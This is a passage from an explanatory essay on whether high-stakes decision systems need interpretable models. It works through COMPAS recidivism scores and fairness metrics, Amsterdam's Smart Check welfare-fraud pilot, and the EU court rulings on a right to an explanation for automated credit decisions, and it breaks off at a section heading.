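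The researchers then subtracted the age curve and trained four kinds of model to predict the rest of the score, with and without race as an input. Including race improved the predictions only slightly. For the most accurate method, it reduced the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that, after accounting for age and criminal history, COMPAS depends at most weakly on race.

Their reconstruction has gaps too. They had none of the 22 answers about work, education and drug use, and criminal history explained surprisingly little of what remained after they removed the effect of age. Only the company can say whether they are right. Two teams approximated the same formula and came to opposite conclusions about race, which is good support for Rudin's first step. The remedy in this case is to disclose the formula, which would not settle a similar dispute about a deep network.

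### A parole refusal and a wrong answer on a form

In 2016 a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because of a high COMPAS score. Rebecca Wexler described the case in a 2017 *New York Times* article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Rodríguez found an error in one of the inputs to his assessment, but when he returned to the board the next year, he still had the same score. He didn't know how the inputs were weighted, so he could not show that the error had affected it. The board released him in 2017, but he had to argue for parole despite the score instead of getting it corrected.

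Rudin and colleagues conclude that defendants need to see the scoring formula as well as their own data. The formula would have helped Rodríguez, who could have calculated his own score. But he could also have made his case if the company had rerun the program with the correct answer. This kind of counterfactual explanation works even if the model is complex and secret, though the company has to cooperate and the board has to trust the company's result. The case is therefore strong evidence that people need to be able to contest their scores, but somewhat weaker evidence that this requires an interpretable model.

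Nobody outside Equivant knows how common such mistakes are. In a talk, Rudin calculated that if each of the 137 answers has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, about 75% of forms will contain a mistake. Many of these mistakes may not affect the score, because Equivant says in a news article that its predictions use only six of the 137 items. At the same error rate, only about 6% of people would have a mistake that could affect their score. Rudin and colleagues read the documentation as suggesting 28 inputs for the general score, which would raise that figure to about 25%.

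Some Broward County scores look wrong. One man with 40 prior charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest possible score for violence. Rudin and colleagues could not tell whether someone had entered his record incorrectly or the formula had produced that score from correct data.

Simple public formulas do not prevent typing errors either. In a California case that Rudin and colleagues describe, someone entered far too short a criminal history into a much simpler scoring system. The defendant was released before trial and murdered a bystander. A simpler form leaves fewer chances for mistakes and makes them easier to find, but someone still has to check the entries.

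### COMPAS against volunteers and a short list of rules

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested whether COMPAS predicts reoffending better than ordinary people do (Route Fifty, *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People*, 2018). They recruited 400 volunteers online and gave them descriptions of real Broward County defendants, with seven facts about each. The volunteers guessed whether each person would commit another crime within two years. Dressel and Farid also fitted a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions.

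Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a project that included Rudin, compared COMPAS with a list of if-then rules. Their algorithm, CORELS, searches for the list with the lowest value of:

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the price of an extra rule. The researchers used 0.005, so a rule had to reduce errors by at least half a percentage point to earn its place. CORELS saves time by skipping combinations that it can prove are worse than the best list so far, and the final list is provably the best one that the available conditions allow. A typical list from the Broward County data was:

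1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The table compares the results. The rule list was tested on a slightly different sample from the other methods, and COMPAS scored 66.0% on the rule list's sample.

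| Method | Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Answers from a 137-question assessment | 65% |
| One volunteer, on average | Seven facts | 63% |
| Volunteers' pooled answers | Seven facts | 67% |
| Two-feature formula | Age and previous convictions | 67% |
| CORELS rule list | Age, sex and prior offences | 66.5% |

None of these methods is very accurate. About 46% of the people in the rule-list study faced a new charge within two years, so predicting no new charge for everyone would have been right 54% of the time.

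The volunteers' result depends heavily on the experiment's design. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues note in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the volunteers saw only facts known to be relevant, learned after each guess whether it was right, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. A judge sorts through far more information and rarely finds out what happened later.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 people. Under the original conditions, they got almost the same result as Dressel and Farid. But when the task was to predict violent crime, for which only 11% of the defendants were later arrested, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, no better than predicting "no" for everyone. People were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. Researchers from the 2018 study contested the new findings, Scientific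 American reported.

A better test is to rank people by risk. On data from another state, Lin and colleagues gave volunteers 15 facts about each person and no feedback. The half that volunteers rated riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than chance. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R, an established risk checklist, and 80% for a logistic regression that the researchers fitted.

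The claim that untrained people predict as well as risk scores therefore holds only under favourable conditions. Rudin's claim about simple models has stronger support, because logistic regression did at least as well as the commercial tools in these comparisons. But neither COMPAS nor the LSI-R is a modern machine learning model. For evidence on machine learning, Rudin cites other studies of reoffending in which interpretable methods were about as accurate as standard machine learning methods.

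An interpretable model can still be a bad basis for a decision. The first CORELS rule predicts arrest for every man aged 18–20 in the data, even if he has no record. A judge who saw that rule might well refuse to use it to jail someone, but could miss the same pattern inside a secret score. Understanding a score also doesn't give a person a way to improve it. In 2025 ProPublica reported on a Louisiana law that bars thousands of prisoners from early release because of a risk score called TIGER. The score relies on factors that prisoners cannot change and ignores their efforts at rehabilitation.

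### An interpretable entry in a credit competition

Credit scoring tests more directly whether opaque machine learning is worth its drawbacks. In 2018 FICO, a US credit-scoring company, held a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model to predict which borrowers would default, and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, the same general type that doctors could edit in the pneumonia case. It won one of the competition's prizes, the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well on the FICO data as opaque models with explanations, and that the organizers had not thought this possible.

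This was only one dataset, and the report comes from a member of the winning team. But the competition's rules were based on a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that did not appear in its data. Entrants who followed the rules had to explain an opaque model that was no more accurate than an interpretable one.

Rudin also describes a type of interpretable model that suits lenders who have to give reasons for refusals. It refuses an application if any one of several conditions is true, for example:

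- the credit history is too short and includes at least one bad debt;
- there are at least four bad debts; or
- there is a recent late payment and a high share of the accounts have been late.

The full model could have hundreds of conditions, but the lender needs to show the applicant only one that applies to her. That condition faithfully explains the refusal because it is enough by itself to cause it. It may be less useful for recourse, because if two conditions apply and the lender mentions only one, she could fix that problem and still be refused.

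### Why two measures of fairness conflict

ProPublica's other main finding came from comparing COMPAS scores with later arrests. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score, as *Algorithmic fairness* recounts. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were almost twice as likely as Black defendants to have received a low score. ProPublica found these gaps without seeing inside the model or reconstructing it, which counts against the claim that regulators need explanations to detect unequal treatment.

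The vendor replied with a different comparison. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) quotes its argument that a given score corresponds to roughly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Both sides could be right, because they were measuring different things. Four quantities make the difference clear:

- **Base rate (p):** the share of a group who reoffend.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
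- **True positive rate (TPR):** the share of reoffenders whom the score labels high-risk.
- **False positive rate (FPR):** the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score labels high-risk.

The vendor's argument concerned PPV, and ProPublica's concerned FPR. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a simple formula connects them:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

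The formula follows from counting people. Correctly labelled reoffenders make up p × TPR of the group. For each of them, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people with a mistaken high-risk label. The false positive rate is the number of mistaken labels divided by the number of people who do not reoffend, who make up 1 − p of the group.

Suppose that half of group A and 30% of group B reoffend, and that PPV and TPR are both 0.7 in each group. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

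| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 350 | 210 |
| Others labelled high-risk | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = about 13% |

People labeled high-risk reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the same share of reoffenders in each group get the label. But a person in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk as such a person in group B.

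Any way of closing the gap makes something else unequal. Labeling fewer people in group A as high-risk could lower its false positive rate to 13% with the same PPV, but the score would then identify only 30% of that group's reoffenders. Labeling another 120 people in group B who would not reoffend would make both false positive rates 30%, but only half of the high-risk labels in group B would be correct. The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same base rate or the high-risk labels are never wrong.

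Chouldechova reports recidivism rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the Broward County data. If the positive predictive value and true positive rate had been equal across the two groups, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger, partly because COMPAS also identified a larger share of the Black defendants who were arrested again than of the white defendants who were.

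No explanation can remove this conflict, because the formula uses only counts of people and so applies to any model. The public CORELS rules produce racial gaps in error rates similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues also tested a rule that predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and no one else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants.

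A readable model makes the source of the gap easier to see. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so a rule that treats young people as risky will label more Black defendants high-risk. People can then debate whether courts should use age at all, but the model cannot settle that debate or show whether arrest records are a fair measure of crime. Holsinger and colleagues quote Dressel and Farid's observation that Black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still exaggerate that group's risk of committing a crime.

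Chouldechova does not think the formula excuses unequal effects. A score that predicts equally well for both groups can still harm one of them disproportionately if a high-risk label leads to a harsher penalty. The amount of harm depends on how courts use the label. A false positive does much less harm when it leads to an offer of help than when it keeps someone in prison.

### Images, text and newer networks for tables

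Rudin's claim about accuracy is mainly about data in tables. She accepts that deep learning has brought large gains for images, and in her talk she distinguishes tables from raw data such as pixels, words and sound waves.

Sometimes an expert can turn raw data into a table. Rudin's team helped develop a score called 2HELPS2B for predicting seizures in critically ill patients from recordings of brain activity. It gives two points for brief rhythmic discharges and one point each for five other signs, including a previous seizure. A score of 1 means a risk of about 12%, and a score of 3 means 50%. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as opaque models and that hospitals using it reduced monitoring time per patient by 64%. Doctors can follow every step of the calculation, but a specialist first has to recognize the signs in the recording, which is the work a deep network would take over.

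For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, such a network might match the head to that of a known clay-coloured sparrow and the throat to another example, then add up the similarities. These comparisons are part of the model's calculation, not post-hoc explanations. Rudin says the networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. However, deep layers still determine what counts as similar. A doctor could see that a network had matched two patches of lung without knowing whether it was responding to fluid or to the scanner's settings.

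Rudin can count these networks as interpretable because her definition covers any model whose form is restricted in a way that makes it useful to someone or reflects knowledge of the subject. This broad definition makes it easier for her to say that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Under the stricter definition, which requires that a person can follow how the model reaches each output, the bird network is only partly interpretable. No model that meets the stricter definition performs nearly as well as a large language model on tasks that require understanding free text.

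Deep learning has also become better at making predictions from tables since Rudin wrote. TabPFN is a neural network trained once, on millions of artificial tables. Given a table of past cases and a new case, it predicts the new case's outcome without further training. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller et al., 2025) reported that TabPFN clearly outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. In a few seconds, it beat a combination of the best older methods tuned for four hours. A successor released in November 2025, TabPFN-2.5, handles up to 50,000 rows.

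These results make it unsafe to assume that a simple model will match the best opaque one on tabular data, but they do not show that the difference is usually large. The main comparison in the TabPFN paper rescaled the results on each dataset so that the best method scored 1 and the worst scored 0, which can make a small difference in accuracy look big. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven types of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

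A better algorithm may do little to improve predictions of rearrest. Two-input formulas, short rule lists and COMPAS are all about 65–68% accurate on the Broward County data, which suggests that accuracy is limited mostly by the information in the records. Even a small improvement could matter, though, because one percentage point means 10,000 more correct predictions among a million people.

Rudin's weaker proposal suits this uncertainty better than a general ban. It would require a court or lender to publish the accuracy of the best interpretable model alongside that of its opaque one, so people could see how much more accurate the opaque model was. COMPAS appears to be no more accurate than an interpretable model.

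## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: explanation and fairness

ProPublica found racial gaps in COMPAS scores by counting errors in each group, without access to the formula. A regulator who could also read the model might find more. Amsterdam's Smart Check, which selected welfare applications for investigation, is a good test of whether that access helps. The city built an interpretable model, measured its errors by group before and during a live trial, and gave the code to journalists. In November 2023, the city abandoned the model because officials could not rule out discrimination.

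### Why Amsterdam wanted an interpretable model

Earlier Dutch systems had done serious harm. The national government used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. It resigned over the scandal in 2021. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, found that Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients by a score based on 315 inputs, including gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments.

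Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and to find real problems in a larger share of its investigations. Its investigators can demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the main article of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, reports that more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since applicants who are overpaid must repay the excess.

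Smart Check used 15 inputs, including a person's assets, any previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity, such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn any prejudice in the investigators' judgements.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, from the same family as the additive model that doctors could edit in the pneumonia case. Staff could read from its curves how much each fact raised or lowered a score. The city promised in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the public Algorithm Register, that the model would make clear which data had led to a flag. Such explanations also suited Dutch case law. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, notes that a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI,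 a national risk-profiling system, partly because it revealed too little about how the system worked. The country's highest social security court has also held that an authority must be able to tell people why it checked them.

### The errors found before launch

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organizations do before introducing a model. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

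Whether a model looks biased depends partly on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
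| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city chose to equalize the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups.

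That choice gives less protection than it appears to. A group's false positive share is its false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that does not need investigating. The figures in the table imply that city staff judged about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants to need investigating. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

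The city reweighted the training data to correct the bias. Suppose that past investigations found a problem in 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western ones. If each non-Western problem case counts as 0.83 of a case and each Western one as 1.25, both groups contribute 50 problem cases. Swapping the two weights balances the cases without a problem in the same way. An input that only separates Western from non-Western applicants then no longer helps to predict whether an investigation found a problem, so training gives it less influence.

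On the earlier applications, this almost removed the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western nationalities. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked the results for parents, and Lighthouse Reports found that gap when it asked the city to run extra tests.

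### The live pilot

From April to August 2023, the city used Smart Check on real applications. According to Çapkurt, the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%). Staff reviewed each flagged application before deciding whether to send it to an investigator.

The bias reversed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them.

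The model flagged too many applications because more than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. If half of the training cases but only 7% of real applications needed investigating, and nothing else differed, an application that scored 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of needing investigation. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low, which the city could easily have fixed.

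The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22% gap would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. Even if the model treated men and women identically, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear in about one pilot in six. A pilot of this size can reveal a large disparity, but it can't show that a model is fair.

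The journalists and the city disagree about whether the model outperformed caseworkers, and neither side's claim is well supported. Lighthouse Reports found that welfare investigations were hardly more likely than before to uncover a problem. The city reported on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The journalists' own accounts conflict on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. If the model fully replaced them, as Lighthouse Reports says, the city could compare it only with results from an earlier period, when the mix of applicants may have been different.

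The project team wanted another 12 months to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped it because the city could not exclude bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can exclude bias with certainty, and that the question is how much is acceptable. The city had chosen a measure of fairness in advance, but a pilot also needs a limit on the gap the city will tolerate and enough applications to measure that gap.

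### What reading the model contributed

Counting errors by group revealed all the disparities: the original bias against non-Western applicants, the caseworkers' different bias, the gap for parents and the reversal in the pilot. These counts also provided the evidence that reweighting had worked on the earlier data. In their published accounts, neither the city nor the journalists credit the model's readable form with revealing any of the disparities.

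No one could have seen the reversal from the curves. The curves are fixed once the model is finished, but its error rates depend on who applies and how many applicants have made mistakes. Even someone who understood the reweighted model perfectly would have needed results from the pilot to know whom it was wrongly flagging.

Interpretability had other uses. Staff who reviewed a flagged application used a checklist to assess, among other things, whether the three most important data points clearly indicated a problem. This may have prevented some needless investigations, but the pilot had no comparison group without the explanation to test this. The journalists built a hypothetical applicant and watched how each fact changed the score. They could have done much the same with an opaque model, as long as the city let them run it.

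The most useful scrutiny of the inputs came from the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates. Its members objected to treating age as a sign of risk, and the city removed age and reduced the number of inputs. To raise that objection, the members needed a list of the inputs and someone to explain it, which the city could have provided for any model.

Applicants may not have benefited from the model's readable form. The city told people on the application form that it was using the algorithm and let them opt out, which nobody did. But Çapkurt could not establish from the published documents whether the city told people why the model had flagged them.

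### Whether counting errors is enough

The philosopher Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) makes the general argument behind these findings. Krishnan holds that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination, and that there are other means. She argues that treating opacity as the problem rules out good solutions too early. A city that wants to avoid wrongly investigating one group more than another can measure that directly. Krishnan says her paper makes no "decisive case" for abandoning the concept of interpretability, as quoted in Pedeferri's (2021) summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*.

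One reply is that counts show a disparity but not its cause. For example, if non-Western applicants have more addresses on file and the curve for addresses rises steeply, a developer who can see the curve knows where to start. The asthma case shows that this can work, since an expert could correct the pneumonia model by changing one term. Amsterdam did not need to find the cause to reduce the disparity in its test data, because reweighting acts on all the inputs at once. But knowing the cause would have helped the city judge whether the input was a legitimate reason for suspicion, and perhaps whether the correction was likely to last.

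Explanations alone cannot show that a feature stands in for ethnicity, though it is often said that they can. A curve can show that the number of addresses affects the model's output, but showing that one group tends to have more addresses requires data about ethnicity or nationality. Explanations can also give false reassurance. Any feature attribution for Smart Check would have given nationality a share of zero because it was not an input, yet the original model wrongly flagged non-Western applicants at nearly twice the rate of others. *Beyond XAI* (2023) similarly criticises research on bias in language processing. Most of the work it describes used feature attribution, which it compares to "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model is fair if it ignores protected characteristics.

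The evidence in favour of explanations often has the same gap. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) says that explanations were essential in revealing bias in models that predicted reoffending by juveniles. The researchers used LIME, a post-hoc method that varies the inputs around one case and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. They found that the models relied largely on facts about a person that do not change over time. A court might object to that, but the finding does not show how much worse the models treated any group.

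Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 articles for *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* and found seven typical claims about how explanations promote fairness. Many of the claims were vague, did not say what fairness requires, or overstated what explanation methods can do. They ask researchers to specify the explanation method, the kind of fairness it promotes, how it does so and who benefits. By that standard, "explainable" in Amsterdam meant mainly that staff could see the main reasons for a flag. That might help them spot a bad flag, but it does not directly make error rates equal.

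Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* against judging fairness by outcomes alone. They give the example of two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The lender's model approves both, so the outcomes look fair, but it penalizes one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. A count of approvals would not show this difference, which could matter to the next applicant with slightly more debt.

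However, they conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. They cite experiments in which researchers built discriminatory models that looked fair when explained with LIME and SHAP, and research that found explanations were less accurate for minorities. Their argument therefore favours models that people can inspect directly, such as Smart Check. Smart Check gave identical scores to applicants with identical inputs, whatever their nationality. Its original version still distributed wrongful flags very unequally, so a regulator who checked only its reasoning would have missed the main problem.

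Simple rules can still discriminate when an organization has no data on the groups concerned, which is where explanations might seem most useful. Amsterdam could compare applicants by citizenship, gender, age and parenthood, but those categories would not reveal bias against Dutch citizens from ethnic minorities, and many organizations hold even less data. The best Dutch example is the national student finance agency, DUO. Between 2012 and 2023, it used a simple set of rules to choose which students to check, and these rules contributed to indirect discrimination.

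*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used DUO's system to test another method for dealing with missing data. The method sorts people into clusters by their recorded data and identifies clusters that the system treats unusually. Experts can then assess whether an affected cluster is likely to contain many people from one ethnic group. This method also relies on counting, and it can work on an opaque model. It can identify groups worth investigating but does not by itself prove discrimination.

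Counting also has limits, because someone has to decide which groups to count, as the gap for parents shows, and combinations of groups quickly become too small. If the city had divided the pilot's 408 flags by gender, Dutch citizenship, parenthood and four age bands, each of the 32 resulting groups would have had about 13 flags on average, too few to reliably detect bias against young migrant mothers. A readable model can help because an expert may notice a suspicious input without waiting for enough errors to accumulate.

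An unequal error rate does not by itself amount to unlawful discrimination. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026) summarizes research by Eindhoven University of Technology for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which found that statistical fairness methods overlap with the legal tests. But under European equality law, an organization can sometimes defend a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a group by showing that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. People need to know which inputs the model uses, and why, to make or contest that defence. Regulators therefore have good reason to demand the list of inputs and the evidence for each one, but they should demand error counts first.

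### Whether to use such a model at all

In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, the Participation Council told the city to stop Smart Check rather than make it fairer. It argued that the project affected citizens' fundamental rights, used their personal data out of proportion to the problem and lacked democratic control. The city took its advice about inputs but went ahead with the project. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, when the city had planned to start the pilot.

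The argument about proportion rested on the council's estimate that about 3% of applications are fraudulent. At that rate, about 47 of the pilot's 1,582 applications would have been fraudulent. Even if the model had flagged all of them, at least 88% of the people it flagged would not have committed fraud. This figure overstates the share of pointless flags, because Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes that could later put people into debt. But it shows why people on benefits might feel that the city was treating them as suspects.

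Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought its tests and safeguards had obscured a more basic mistake. He argued that correcting the bias against migrants as a whole could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain areas, worse off. He also questioned whether a government may use other people's past behaviour to judge what a citizen will do, and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Amnesty International's *Briefing algoritmebeleid* (2023) says experience shows that it is virtually impossible to develop such systems without bias.

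Defenders of the project reply that caseworkers are biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping it meant choosing to return to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. This is a good answer to the claim that a city should reject any model that shows bias, but a weaker one to the Participation Council, whose longtime member Anke van der Vliet says the council had always considered the manual process discriminatory. If too many people face intrusive investigations for too little reason, the remedy is to investigate fewer people, whether a person or a model selects them.

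That is a political choice, and neither a readable model nor a table of error rates can settle it. The tests before the pilot did give the city evidence that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

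## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

Amsterdam's welfare applicants may never have learned why Smart Check flagged them. EU and US law give people a right to the reasons for some automated decisions, and the most detailed ruling on what those reasons must contain came from a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. These laws mainly reflect the argument that people need explanations to challenge a decision. Other rules cover whether a model treats groups equally. US authorities have recently cut back some of those rules but kept the duty to give reasons.

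### An explanation that contradicted the refusal

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a new or extended contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had found her credit standing too low in an automated assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on the case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which identifies the customer only as CK.

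CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her any more because its method was a trade secret. It had already sent her a score and explained that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this explanation insufficient.

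The explanation also seemed to contradict the refusal. According to a Vienna court that later took up the case, the information CK received suggested that her credit was very good. But the assessment that led to the refusal had rated her as unable to pay even €10 a month.

Winning in court did not get CK an explanation. The city council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough, although it had told her nothing new. She sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's list had four items:

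- the personal data the company had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value she had received for each factor; and
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its account. The Vienna court thought nobody could verify the explanation with less. In February 2022 it asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required this much disclosure. The Court answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK first won.

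### What a company has to explain

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them was made. Lawyers had disputed this for years, because the regulation mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions, and the Court reasoned that they cannot do so effectively unless they understand the reasons for the decision.

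The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the company from giving one.

The Court held that handing over the algorithm is not enough, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. For example, a lender could not comply by sending an applicant the weights of a deep network. The ruling does not stop a company from giving out a simple formula, as long as the company explains it.

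The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. CK was entitled to an explanation of the assessment that had counted against her. If that assessment differed from the favourable one she had received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference. A plausible description of how credit scores usually work would not be enough, and neither would a post-hoc explanation that reproduced the score using different factors.

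The Court also distinguished the right to an explanation from the right to see the underlying data. Under another part of Article 15, a person can see the personal data a company holds about her and check that they are correct. The Court indicated that these data include her credit profile.

### The suggestion about varying the data

The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce even for an opaque model.

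How much a counterfactual helps an applicant depends on which inputs it concerns. If a higher income would have changed the result, the applicant knows what to work towards. CK's assessment used socio-demographic data. Telling her that she would have passed if she were older or lived elsewhere would do little or nothing to help her pass a later assessment, but it could help her contest the decision, because she could argue that the company should not have judged her by her age or address.

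The suggestion offers weaker protection than the expert's list in one respect. Dun & Bradstreet would choose which data to vary, run the test and report the result, and CK could not repeat it. The Vienna court had warned that the right would be useless if companies could give false information, and it had reason to, since Dun & Bradstreet's first explanation appeared to contradict the facts.

The Court of Justice did not give CK a right to other people's scores. If a company says the information is protected, a regulator or judge has to examine it on her behalf. The Court interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute itself, so it also left the choice of explanation to the Vienna court.

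### Trade secrets

Austrian law normally denied people access to information about their data if disclosure would compromise a company's trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's personal data.

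Dun & Bradstreet had some reason to keep its formula secret, since it sells credit scores and a competitor could copy a published formula. But the company had been deciding for itself how far its secrecy should limit CK's rights, and the ruling gives that decision to someone with no stake in the outcome. The GDPR binds the staff of data protection authorities to professional secrecy, so the company can disclose the formula to them without making it public.

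A similar procedure would have helped Glenn Rodríguez, because a judge with access to the COMPAS formula could have checked whether the error in his assessment mattered. But the procedure requires time and expertise. The Vienna court needed an expert even to decide what to ask for, and few people would go to court over a phone contract.

### When a score counts as a decision

The right to an explanation in CK's case depends on Article 22, which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect. Credit agencies could argue that they never make such decisions, because they only produce a score and the lender or phone company decides what to do with it. If that argument held, a refused applicant would have a right to an explanation only from that company, which often does not know how the agency calculated the score.

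The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. An agency whose scores largely determine the outcome now has to explain them itself. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) discusses what the two rulings mean in practice.

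The phrase "draws strongly" is open to interpretation. A bank that refuses everyone below a certain score clearly draws strongly on the score. A loan officer who also considers an applicant's savings, job and history with the bank may not, and the applicant might then have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. This gives companies a reason to have a person make the final decision, even if that person rarely departs from the score. Two newer EU laws cover many of the decisions in which a person takes part.

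### Newer EU rights that cover decisions with a human involved

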